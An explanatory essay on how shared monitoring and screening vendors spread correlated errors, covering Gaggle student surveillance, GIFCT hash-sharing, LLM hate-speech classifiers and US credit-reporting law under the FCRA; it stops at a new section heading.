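Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would be more likely to find a job under separate algorithms. They set this case aside because it would mean that separate algorithms created more jobs. In monitoring, however, fixed thresholds are common, and the number of flags depends on how many people cross them. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that sharing an algorithm would probably be more exclusionary for film awards, since every awards body can honour the same actor. Bans are similar,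 since every organisation can ban the same person.

With fixed thresholds, the argument about groups holds too. Separate systems flag a group everywhere only if every one of them flags it. A group cannot be excluded by coming second, as it can in hiring, so ten independent systems are less likely to all share a bias than one system is to have it.

The objection therefore still largely applies to watchlists, platform bans and account closures. It applies less where the flag helps to allocate something scarce. A landlord who rejects one tenant usually lets the flat to another, so shared tenant screening mostly changes who gets housing rather than how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about loans and university places. A tenant whom every landlord wrongly rejects is still harmed, but separate systems would have left someone else without a flat.

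#### When the shared model is more accurate

The comparison also changes if the shared vendor makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose the vendor in the ten-client example wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people, while each separate system still flags 5%. Out of 100,000 innocent people, the vendor gives 1,000 ten false flags each. That makes 10,000 false flags, compared with 50,000 from the separate systems.

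If the separate systems err independently, about 40,100 people receive at least one false flag, but only six receive five or more. On the second measure, the less accurate separate systems are much better than the shared vendor. If their errors are as correlated as in the half-shared case, about 3,400 people receive five or more false flags, and the shared vendor's 1,000 looks preferable. However, only eight people in the half-shared case are flagged by all ten clients, so separate systems still protect people better against being shut out completely. The case for sharing depends on how independent the separate systems would be. Kim and colleagues found similar errors across language models, which suggests that the systems might not be very independent.

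A shared vendor's failures to flag are also correlated across clients. If each of ten independent systems misses a fraudster 20% of the time, the chance that all ten miss the same one is about one in ten million. If all ten clients use one model on the same data, that chance is 20%. Clients therefore have their own reason to worry about correlation.

Market pressure may do less to correct the problem than it does in hiring. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an employer can profit by finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks. But a shop that admits a banned customer gains little if the ban was wrong and risks a theft if it was right.

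### What the technical remedies cost

#### Randomising near the threshold

Creel's preferred alternative is for individual firms to randomise. In a talk announced by RuCCS (2024), a cognitive science centre at Rutgers University, Creel proposed judging fairness across all the decisions a person faces instead of one model at a time. Choosing randomly near the threshold is attractive because scores there are a poor guide to who deserves to be flagged.

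Suppose ten clients flag everyone who scores above 0.60. They then agree that, for each person who scores between 0.55 and 0.65, every client will toss its own coin to decide whether to flag them. An innocent person who scores 0.62 previously received ten flags and now receives five on average, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of receiving all ten. An innocent person who scores 0.58 previously received none and now also receives five on average. Both are almost certain to receive at least one. This is an improvement if the main harm comes from being shut out by every client, but not if a single flag can lead to an arrest or a dismissal.

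If the vendor randomises a decision once and sends the result to every client, the errors remain fully shared. If a shop randomises again at each visit, a regular customer will eventually be flagged. Clients also have to explain to a flagged person that chance played a part. Randomising near the threshold doesn't help someone whom the model wrongly scores at 0.95.

The argument for lotteries is also weaker for flags than for jobs. Another abstract on PhilPeople, for a 2024 paper that Creel co-wrote, argues that dividing scarce resources fairly often requires randomness. Flags are not scarce, so a client that is unsure about everyone between 0.55 and 0.65 could flag none of them, though it would then miss more real offenders.

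#### Combining models

A vendor can use an ensemble, which is a set of models used together, in two ways. It can average the models' scores, which is how Hedden and Raghavan answer the objection about information. Averaging can reduce the number of mistakes, but every client still receives the same answer about each person, so all clients share the mistakes that remain. The vendor can instead pick one of the models at random for each client, which spreads the mistakes out but loses the accuracy gained by averaging.

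Random selection reduces accuracy only slightly if the vendor has several equally good models that disagree about individuals, but the vendor still has to build, test and maintain all of them. According to a 2025 abstract on PhilPeople, sets of equally good models may not deliver the fairer outcomes that their supporters expect. When qualified candidates outnumber the available places, there are many equally good ways to choose among them, and the models may not reflect that full range.

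#### Training models to make different mistakes

A vendor could also train several models to try to avoid shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to do this while keeping each model accurate. It measures "conjunctive error", the chance that all the models are wrong about the same person.

The simplest method is to train each model on separate data. If *q* is the chance that training produces a model that is wrong about a particular person, the chance that *t* independently trained models are all wrong about that person is *q* to the power *t*. If *q* is 20%, five models would all be wrong roughly once in 3,000 times. Training five models this way requires five times as much data as training one.

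A vendor with a fixed amount of data can instead split it to train separate models. Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier result for two models, each trained on half the data, or *n* examples. If *d* measures how complex the models can be, their joint error (the chance that both get the same case wrong) is at most of order *d/n*, while the general guarantee for a single model is of order (*d/n*) log(*n/d*). Splitting can therefore produce fewer shared errors than giving everyone one model trained on all the data. But each model learns from less data and may be less accurate, so individual clients could see more mistakes. The result also assumes that one of the rules the models can learn is perfectly accurate, which is optimistic for a task like predicting theft.

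Retraining on the same data with new random settings takes less data than splitting, but it helps only if the randomness of training caused the mistake. Cohen and colleagues show that the joint error can fall exponentially with the number of models if the training method is "replicable", meaning that it gives nearly the same predictions when trained on different samples with the same random settings. Replicability requires so much data that they recommend splitting the data instead, unless a vendor needs replicability for another reason.

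Retraining does not help if the data lack the relevant people. If 1 in 10,000 people has an unusual but harmless pattern of behaviour, a random training set of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. All the models trained on it may then flag such people, because nothing in the data shows that the pattern is harmless. With 50,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case this need for more data is unavoidable. They also show that building every model on the same pretrained system can add another source of shared error.

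Their measure suits a job applicant, who needs only one offer and so benefits if even one model is right. It is less suited to monitoring, because it does not count someone wrongly banned by nine shops out of ten as a joint failure. Clients also have little reason to pay for a vendor to vary its models between clients. Each wants the most accurate model it can get, and the benefit of variety goes mainly to flagged people, who are not the vendor's customers.

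## Who decides what counts as a violation?

False positives are easy to identify when a flag concerns a plain fact, such as whether someone owes a debt. They are harder to identify when the flag marks a message as hateful or a student as a cause for concern, because reasonable people can disagree about the same evidence. Someone has to decide what counts as hateful or concerning before the software can flag it. When a vendor decides, clients often adopt the decision without discussing it.

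### The choices built into a monitoring product

Gaggle, an American vendor, scans what students write and store on their school accounts. The system it described in a letter to three US senators (Gaggle, 2021) required someone to make value judgments at several points.

The vendor first chooses the categories. Gaggle looks for signs of self-harm, bullying, abuse and school violence, and its keyword list once included LGBTQ+ terms. The digital-rights group EFF objected that flagging a phrase like "am I gay" implied that the phrase was dangerous, and that such flags had outed some students. Gaggle removed the terms, citing "greater acceptance of queer kids in schools", according to a news report quoted in Downes's *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns*. That reason is a judgment about society, not about how accurately the software found the words.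 Gaggle serves more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 school districts, according to the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property's *Beyond the Classroom*, so a single edit to the list can change monitoring for all of them.

A model then learns the categories from labelled examples. Gaggle's staff marked items as "concerning" or "not relevant", and an average training set contained 45 million of them. The company tested each new model on another 25 million labelled items. This test measures how well the model reproduces the staff's judgment, so if the staff consistently treat gloomy poetry as concerning, a model that does the same will pass.

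Someone also has to decide how concerning an item must be before the client hears about it. At Gaggle, human reviewers did part of this work. One checked whether the software had flagged a false positive, and a second used the context to judge how severe and urgent the matter was.

The remaining decision is how to respond to a flag. Gaggle emailed the school about concerning items and telephoned about immediate threats. If a child's life seemed to be in danger and nobody at the school responded to three attempts to make contact, it asked the police to check on the child. Schools' responses vary widely. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made in a chat with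 friends. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended.

Other products divide these choices differently. CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening product, lets landlords set the criteria, while Watcher, which monitors AI agents, grades its findings by severity.

### What a threshold weighs

The threshold can look like a technical setting, but it expresses a view about which mistake is worse. Suppose a model estimates a probability *p* that a post breaks the rules. If the client removes the post, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the removal is a mistake, which costs the client C_FP (the cost of a false positive). If the client leaves the post up, there is a chance of *p* that it has missed a violation, which costs C_FN (the cost of a false negative). Removal has the lower expected cost when

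(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The formula assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of posts scored 0.7 break the rules.

Suppose a children's game and a news forum rent the same classifier. The game loses $1 when it wrongly removes a post and $4 when it misses a violation, because parents complain. These costs are reversed for the forum, because its readers value open debate.

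| | Children's game | News forum |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the client of a wrongful removal | $1 | $4 |
| Cost to the client of a missed violation | $4 | $1 |
| Best threshold for the client | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Best threshold if the user's $5 loss counts too | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If the vendor's default setting is 0.5, it suits neither client. The game leaves up a post that scores 0.3, at an expected cost of $1.20, compared with $0.70 for removing it. The forum removes a post that scores 0.6, at an expected cost of $1.60, compared with $0.60 for leaving it up. A default of 0.5 is right only for a client for which both mistakes cost the same. Either client could change the setting, but it would first have to work out its own costs and check whether the vendor's scores are calibrated.

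The user whose post disappears also loses something, and neither company pays for it. If *L* is that loss, the threshold becomes

(C_FP + L) / (C_FP + L + C_FN)

A loss of $5 raises the game's best threshold from 0.20 to 0.60. The game would therefore save money by removing a post that scores 0.4, even though the post should stay up when everyone's losses are counted. Missed violations can also harm outsiders, such as a child whom a stranger approaches through the game. Adding that harm to C_FN lowers the threshold. The formula makes these losses explicit, but somebody still has to decide how much each is worth.

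Sharing a vendor does not change the best threshold if it multiplies every cost equally. If ten clients act on the same flag, a false positive and a missed violation each cost ten times as much in total. The threshold should rise only if ten bans hurt a person more than ten times as much as one, which is plausible for someone who has nowhere else to go. If ten bans cost the user $100 instead of $50, the average loss is $10 per client, and the best thresholds rise to 0.73 for the game and 0.93 for the forum.

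### How platforms outsource moderation

Online platforms have three main ways to outsource decisions about their users' posts. They can hire contract reviewers, rent a classifier or check uploads against a shared database of known material.

When a platform uses contract reviewers, an outside firm supplies the people but the platform normally supplies the rules, so it keeps most of its control over the standard. Reviewers still have to interpret the rules in borderline cases. Monitoring vendors may also use contractors, which puts another company between the decision and the person it affects. Gaggle says trained safety professionals check its flags, but a lawsuit in Kansas alleges that it outsources the reviews, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

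A vendor that supplies a classifier also supplies the standard for what counts as a violation. Jigsaw, a technology incubator that Google created, developed Perspective API, which detects "toxic" comments for other platforms. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek reports that its users included Taringa!, then the second-largest social platform in Latin America. Douek warns that such services can carry the biases in one platform's data into other platforms' moderation. Researchers had already raised concerns that Perspective disadvantaged marginalised communities.

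Platforms that use a shared database rely on decisions others have made about particular files. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which converts an image into a hash, a numerical fingerprint that software can compare with others. Organisations such as the UK's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keep lists of hashes of child sexual abuse images, and platforms use the lists to block copies before they appear. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025.

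This category leaves less room for value judgments than most. *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), explains that the IWF checks whether each item meets a criminal threshold. Almost everyone agrees that such material should be removed. Mistakes can still spread widely. In 2008 the IWF wrongly listed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in the UK could not edit any page on Wikipedia.

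Some companies now share information about accounts as well as files. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs a programme called Lantern to fight child sexual exploitation online. A company that detects abuse can send other members a signal about the account, a web address or a pattern of behaviour. Lantern contributed to more than 350,000 enforcement actions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*.

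### The shared database of terrorist material

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a hash database for terrorist and violent extremist material, which is much harder to define. Social media companies hesitated to create the database in early 2016 because they feared that it would include legitimate speech. They announced it by the end of that year, after European legislators threatened them with regulation. The forum had 39 member companies by 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025). GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic among those that joined that year.

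Suppose a reviewer at one member company of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) decides that a video is terrorist propaganda. The company computes a hash of the video and adds it to the shared database, with labels for the type of content, the group behind it and the behaviour involved. Other members regularly compare the content on their own platforms with the database. Each decides what to do about a match, because GIFCT does not dictate enforcement. Someone who posts the video on a second platform may therefore lose the post because of the first company's decision, and may have no way of knowing that.

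Matching can also involve judgment. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds files that look similar. A perceptual hash can therefore catch an edited copy of a propaganda video, but it might also catch a news report that includes the same footage.

GIFCT's inclusion rules limit what members may add. At first they covered images and videos from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, so the companies could rely on a public body's definition. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers make of their own violence. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos and links to listed material. GIFCT acknowledges that the counterterrorism field has a bias towards Islamist extremism, and presents these expansions partly as a way to correct it. Each expansion widened the range of posts that one member's decision could affect on other platforms.

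#### Douek's criticism

Douek calls arrangements like this "content cartels", meaning platforms working together to remove content or people "without adequate oversight". She accepts that cooperation can be useful but objects that it makes decisions harder to trace. When she wrote in 2020, nobody outside the consortium knew what was in the GIFCT database or who had added each item, and no independent body had an established way to audit or challenge the entries. If one platform listed an image by mistake, the others became more likely to remove it too, and each could avoid the blame.

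Douek also argues that joint action makes debatable decisions look more settled than they are. After a gunman livestreamed the Christchurch massacre in 2019, GIFCT members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes to the database. Outsiders could not tell whether any of these hashes came from legitimate news reports, or what share of the circulating versions of the video they covered. A technical term like "hashing" can also make a decision about what counts as propaganda sound like a measurement.

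Terrorist material is hard to classify without context. Facebook's head of counterterrorism acknowledged that academics, activists and journalists may share it for legitimate reasons, but a hash contains no information about why someone posted a file. Douek points to the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses and lost more than 100,000 videos when YouTube deleted them. In 2019 a French government unit told the Internet Archive, a digital library, that more than 500 of its links were terrorist propaganda, including recordings of the American public-affairs channel C-SPAN. Both examples show how badly people can misjudge this kind of material, though neither shows an error in GIFCT's database.

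GIFCT has since answered part of the criticism. GIFCT (2022) reported that its own staff had taken over management of the database from the member consortium. It has an Independent Advisory Committee, and its annual report now covers the database's composition and inclusion rules (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that a research consortium on terrorism helped review the rules and that GIFCT planned to carry out the resulting recommendations during 2025. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* regards steps like these as a foundation, but participants in the discussion it describes wanted continuous rather than occasional human rights checks.

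These changes give outsiders more information, but not much power over individual entries. An advisory committee can ask questions, but accountability in Bovens's sense also requires someone who can impose consequences. Members can record that they disagree with a label or think an item breaks the inclusion rules. GIFCT describes no similar mechanism for the people who posted the material. A user in the EU can appeal to a platform under the Digital Services Act, but that platform may not have created the label.

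#### Why small platforms need help

Douek herself sets out the main objection to her argument, that small platforms cannot do this work alone. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its technology for detecting copyright violations, far more than a start-up could afford. If only the large platforms can meet a standard, imposing it on everyone may drive their competitors out of business.

JustPaste.it, a content-sharing site that its owner, Mariusz Żurawek, ran alone from Poland, became popular with people spreading propaganda for Islamic State. Żurawek struggled to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove all Arabic content. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic way to identify the propaganda. GIFCT's shared database may well have prevented many more wrongful removals on his site than it caused.

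Platforms that act separately can also move a problem without solving it. When the messaging app Telegram removed some Islamic State accounts, their users moved to Riot. When Riot also cracked down, they moved to TamTam, which was smaller and had less capacity to respond.

These are good reasons to share labels and tools, but they do not justify secrecy about how the labels are made. The JustPaste.it case also shows a weakness in the principle that each member decides for itself, because the platforms that gain most from a shared database are often the least able to challenge its labels. Żurawek needed help because he struggled with Arabic content, so he was poorly placed to check whether a label on an Arabic video was right.

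### Classifiers that disagree about the same text

A platform that rents a classifier must choose between products that may apply different standards. *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on hate-speech detection, reviews earlier research and finds that large language models often disagree markedly about the same content. It concludes that they do not share a single, stable notion of hate speech. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes make a similar point in the title of their 2025 paper on inconsistencies between models, *Model-Dependent Moderation*.

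*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) compared how four language models classified texts from three hate-speech datasets with the datasets' existing labels. The researchers also assigned each model personas based on the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. On the CREHate dataset, Ministral-8B-Instruct diverged from the existing labels more than the other three models did, often in 70% of cases or more. On the Davidson dataset, almost all the models frequently diverged in more than 70% of cases. The labels from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also varied substantially between personas.

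Rates this high probably do not reflect ordinary mistakes, since random guessing between two labels would be wrong only half the time. It seems more likely that the models and the people who labelled the data used the categories differently. The experiment compared each model with existing labels, not with the other models, but models that differ from the same labels at different rates must also disagree with each other about some texts. Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are small, old models by the standards of late 2026, so their exact percentages are weak evidence about current products.

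The labels used to judge accuracy can be disputed. *xList-Hate* notes that annotators' backgrounds and group membership influence their judgments, while language models' biases reflect their training data and the aims their developers train them towards. If six of ten annotators call a post hateful and the majority view becomes the official answer, a model that agrees with the other four is counted as making an error. A vendor that advertises 95% accuracy is therefore reporting how often its model agrees with a particular group of people.

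This disagreement is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that language models tend to make the same mistakes. Their largest tests used multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, but there is no agreed set of correct answers for hate speech. Models can also agree far more often than chance would predict and still differ on many borderline posts.

Switching vendors can change what a platform's users may post, even if its published rules stay the same. The staff who buy the product may compare prices and accuracy figures without asking whose judgments the accuracy figures reflect.

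### Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. In one ten-month period, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. Lurye, who analysed the district's records for the Associated Press, found that school officials judged almost two-thirds of these alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 about homework.

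In one photography class, Gaggle mistook students' pictures for nudity. The system deleted the files from the students' school accounts, and staff called the students to the principal's office. Some students had copies on their own devices, which showed the alarm was false. Natasha Torkzaban, another student, said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

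A false-alarm rate of two-thirds does not by itself show that the threshold was too low. It means the district acted on alerts that had, on average, a one-in-three chance of being real, and some had a lower chance. Under the formula for setting thresholds, that is reasonable if missing a real case is at least twice as bad as raising a false alarm. For a possible suicide, most people would put the ratio far higher. At 50 to 1, the best threshold would be about 2%, and the district should have accepted many more false alarms than it received. Officials defended the system on similar grounds, saying it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. One school board member spoke of "the trade for the greater good".

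This argument works only if a false alarm does little harm. That may be true if the alarm leads to a short conversation with a counsellor, but the girl in Tennessee spent a night in jail, and her parents say she was strip-searched. If the harm to a wrongly flagged student is 100 on the same scale, the best threshold rises from 2% to 67%. A vendor therefore cannot choose a sensible default without knowing what its clients do with the alerts. School monitoring is also unusual because either mistake may harm the student being monitored, who may be interrogated after a false alarm or get no help if the system misses that they are suicidal.

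The Lawrence figures rest on school officials' judgments and do not show how many students in danger the system missed. Outsiders cannot easily compare them with other districts' figures, because vendors keep their false-alert rates private and only some schools track them. If Gaggle still followed the procedure it described in 2021, two of its reviewers had examined each item before the district received an alert. In that case, much of the disagreement was between Gaggle's staff and school staff over what deserved attention.

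In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the district. They allege that the monitoring violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, and the Fourth, which prohibits unreasonable searches. They also allege that Gaggle often intercepted students' requests for mental health help before a teacher or counsellor could read them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025). If so, flagging a message could delay the help the system was meant to bring.

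The district's contract with Gaggle ended that summer, and the district switched to a similar vendor, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a school board vote. It then argued that the switch should end the case. Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected this argument in April 2026, writing that, apart from changing vendor, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior", according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She dismissed the claims of students who had already graduated and removed the school board and two administrators as defendants, but the constitutional claims against the district continue. The district says it needs monitoring software to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney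 fees to students* (2026).

Student journalists had to go to court even to learn about the change of vendor. They requested the contracts and internal messages, and the district delayed for months. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Vratil found the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. A jury trial is due to begin on 4 January 2027. The district is the only remaining defendant, so the trial will probably focus more on its decision to monitor students than on how Gaggle decided what to flag.

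## What do credit bureaus show about dividing duties?

The Lawrence trial will test only the client's duties. In credit reporting, by contrast, US law has long given the vendor its own duties to the people it reports on.

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described a company whose files on 45 million people covered drinking, adultery and "general reputation", with much of the information gathered from neighbours. Someone who lost a job because of such a file might never learn it existed. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), two job applicants who are suing an AI hiring vendor, recount this history in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*.

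### Separate duties for each party

Consumer reporting agencies, such as credit bureaus, have the most duties. Under the U.S. Code, they must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information in their reports. They must show people their files on request, including the sources. They may sell reports only for purposes the law permits, and they must leave out most adverse information that is more than seven years old.

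The U.S. Code's *§ 1681s–2* bars the furnisher, such as a card company, from reporting information that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is wrong. If the furnisher later finds a mistake in what it reported, it must promptly send the agency a correction.

The U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports* requires a company that uses a consumer report, such as a bank, to notify a person when it takes adverse action based wholly or partly on that report. The notice must include any credit score the company relied on, name the agency that supplied the report, give the agency's contact details and explain that the agency did not make the decision. A refused borrower therefore learns which company supplied the report and which one acted on it. This prevents some of the confusion that arises when a vendor and its client each say the other decided.

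Kistler and Bhaumik summarise the employer's further duties. An employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a chance to dispute it. The agency may not supply the report until the employer certifies that it follows these rules, so the agency has some responsibility for how its client behaves.

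### One disputed debt

Suppose a card company reports a $2,000 unpaid debt for Maria Lopez, but the debt belongs to another woman with the same name. A bank sees the debt in a credit bureau's report and refuses Lopez a car loan. The bank's notice tells her which bureau to contact. She asks for her file, finds the debt and disputes it.

The U.S. Code's *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the bureau to investigate free of charge and finish within 30 days. The bureau can take up to 15 more days if Lopez sends relevant information during the first 30, unless it has already found that the debt is wrong or can't be verified. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must notify the card company and pass on all the relevant information she provided.

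The card company must then investigate, review that information and report back before the bureau's deadline. If it finds that the debt isn't hers, it must also tell every other nationwide bureau to which it reported the debt. The bureau must correct or delete the entry and send her the result and a revised report within five business days of finishing. The bureau can restore the debt later only if the card company certifies that the information is complete and accurate, and it must tell Lopez if it does.

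If nobody can establish whose debt it is, the bureau must still delete or correct the entry, because the Act treats information the bureau cannot verify the same as information it knows to be wrong, so Lopez does not have to prove that the debt isn't hers. If the card company insists that the debt is hers and the bureau agrees, she can add a short statement of her side to the file, and future reports containing the debt must include the statement or a summary of it.

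The correction may not reach everyone who saw the debt. Lopez has to ask the bureau to send it to other companies, and she has to name them. She can name companies that received her report in the previous six months, or two years if they obtained it for employment. The procedure does not require the bank to reconsider her loan.

Her right to sue also depends on where she sends the dispute. If it reaches the card company through the bureau, she can sue the card company for failing to investigate properly. If she complains only to the card company, the Act leaves enforcement to public authorities. They are also the only ones who can enforce the card company's duty to report accurate information. A person who goes straight to the source of the mistake may therefore have fewer rights than one who goes through the bureau.

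### What counts as a reasonable procedure

An agency can follow the Act and still report something false. On 25 June 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled in a case where two of an agency's background checks on a man had listed his twin brother's speeding ticket. The agency had searched the North Dakota courts' website for the man's full name and date of birth, and the website had returned his brother's conviction. The state court records grouped the brothers in one "case jacket" and listed each as an alias of the other.

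The man argued that the agency should have had a procedure for twins and people with similar names, and that inconsistencies such as different driver's licence numbers should have prompted it to look further. The report listed the ticket in its criminal section but showed a clean driving record elsewhere. According to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit affirms consumer reporting agency's reliance on court website* (2026), the judges held that an agency may rely on a source it reasonably believes is reputable unless it has notice of systemic problems. They found no proof that the agency knew the man was a twin, and said that requiring it to look beyond the face of court records would substantially increase costs.

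The Act therefore requires reasonable care but does not guarantee a correct report. An agency does not have to pay for every mistake in a public record, so a person with unusual circumstances can be left with the loss. That person may have the same problem with every agency that searches the same records in the same way, because each can reasonably rely on the same mistaken source. A dispute might correct one agency's report, but the others may repeat the error until the court corrects its records.

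A much weaker matching procedure led to *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The credit bureau TransUnion had flagged him on his credit report as a potential match for a name on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others American businesses generally may not deal with. The dealer would not sell him the car, and his wife bought it in her own name.

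TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Suppose one name on such a list belongs to one listed person and 500 other people. Matching by name alone flags all 500. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 55 years, or about 20,000 days, the chance that at least one of them shares the listed person's birth date is about 1 in 40. Checking birth dates would therefore usually clear all 500. It would not help twins with similar names, because they share a birth date, which is why the procedure in the Eighth Circuit case could be reasonable and still fail.

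### Who could recover in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully violated the Act and awarded the class more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then considered whether everyone in the class had suffered the concrete harm required to claim damages in federal court.

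The parties agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of these people to potential creditors during the seven-month class period. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 had suffered harm similar to defamation and could pursue their claim that TransUnion had failed to use reasonable procedures. The other 6,332, about 77% of the class, could not. The majority compared an alert that stays in the bureau's file to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

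Ramirez's class also complained about how TransUnion told them of the alerts. The company sent each person a copy of their file without the alert, then a separate letter that mentioned the possible match but left out the required summary of their rights. The Court allowed only Ramirez to recover on those claims because there was no evidence that the format had harmed anyone else.

The ruling makes practical sense, since a false alert that nobody reads cannot cause anyone to be refused a loan. But the 6,332 people had the same alert from the same faulty procedure, and whether a creditor saw it depended largely on when they applied for credit. The Court accepted that a person at serious and imminent risk of future harm may ask a federal court for an order to prevent it, but this is less useful to people who don't know they are on the list. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that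 state courts might still hear the claims the majority had turned away.

Not all state courts offer an easy alternative. After an earlier Supreme Court ruling on concrete harm in 2016, more FCRA claims began or stayed in state courts, according to the law firm Littler. California's appeal courts disagree about whether plaintiffs in the state's courts must also show concrete harm.

### How well disputes correct errors

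The best-known measurement of errors in credit reports is old. For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, had 1,001 people review their reports from the three nationwide bureaus with help from trained assistants. About 26% found at least one potentially important error and disputed it. A bureau changed at least one report for 21% of participants, and a credit score changed for 13%. For about 5%, the score change was large enough to move them into a better risk category, which could mean a lower interest rate.

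About four in five of the people who filed disputes therefore got at least some change, which suggests that the procedure often works for people who use it. However, these participants had help that most borrowers do not have, and they filed disputes only because the study asked them to read their reports. An error rate also needs a clear definition, because the same study gives a rate of 26% if "error" means a mistake that someone alleged, 21% if it means one that a bureau changed, and 5% if it means one that affected a person's risk category.

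A bureau's decision not to change a report doesn't prove that the report was right. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes. Nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong, while the rest now accepted it.

Newer figures come from people who volunteered to check their credit reports for the non-profit Consumer Reports. In its 2021 study, *A Broken System*, 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers found at least one error. In a 2024 exercise with the advocacy group WorkMoney, 44% did, and 27% found errors that could affect their finances. The increase does not show that reports became less accurate, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer and the studies relied on volunteers' own judgment of what was wrong.

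#### Disputes as codes

The bureaus handle too many disputes to investigate each one from scratch. They use a shared system called e-OSCAR, which converts a person's explanation into standard codes such as "not his/hers", sometimes with a short note. The CFPB's 2012 study of the credit-reporting system found that the bureaus forwarded about 85% of disputes to furnishers and resolved the other 15% themselves. At that time they generally did not forward the documents people sent as evidence, but they have since added a way to attach them.

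The card company would learn from the code that Maria Lopez denies owning the account. An employee or a program might then compare the name and address in the dispute with those in the company's records. If the company has already put her address on the other woman's account, the details will match, and the company will wrongly confirm that the account is hers. A useful investigation would have to look at evidence outside those records, such as the signature on the original application. Checking a claim with its source is quick, but it is a poor way to find the source's own mistakes.

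#### The suit against Experian

The CFPB alleges that this happens routinely. In January 2025 it sued Experian, another of the three nationwide bureaus, for what it called sham investigations. According to the CFPB, Experian often fails to give furnishers all the relevant information, and accepts their answers even when they are improbable or come from a furnisher it has reason to distrust. The CFPB also alleges that errors reappear in reports after Experian has removed them. Experian denies violating the Act.

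Much of the litigation so far has concerned the deadline for suing. Experian asked the court to dismiss the case in a *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss*, and the judge at first dismissed the claims as too late. The CFPB replied that an agreement to pause the deadline had left out the defendant by mistake. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) reports that the judge found this sufficient for the case to continue. Experian filed its answer on 3 November 2025 and demanded a jury trial. The judge did not decide in these rulings whether Experian's investigations were adequate.

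People complain about credit reporting far more than about any other financial product the CFPB covers. The CFPB's annual report for 2024 counted about 3.2 million complaints, roughly 2.7 million of them about credit or consumer reporting. These figures measure demand for help rather than the number of errors, since one person can complain several times about the same entry, and the bureaus say that credit-repair companies submit many of the complaints.

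The evidence on the Act is mixed. The Act gives people a file they can inspect, a named company to contact and a deadline, and many who use these rights get a correction. It does much less to stop a bureau from accepting what a furnisher says without checking it, or to help people who never check their file.

### Is an AI hiring score a consumer report?

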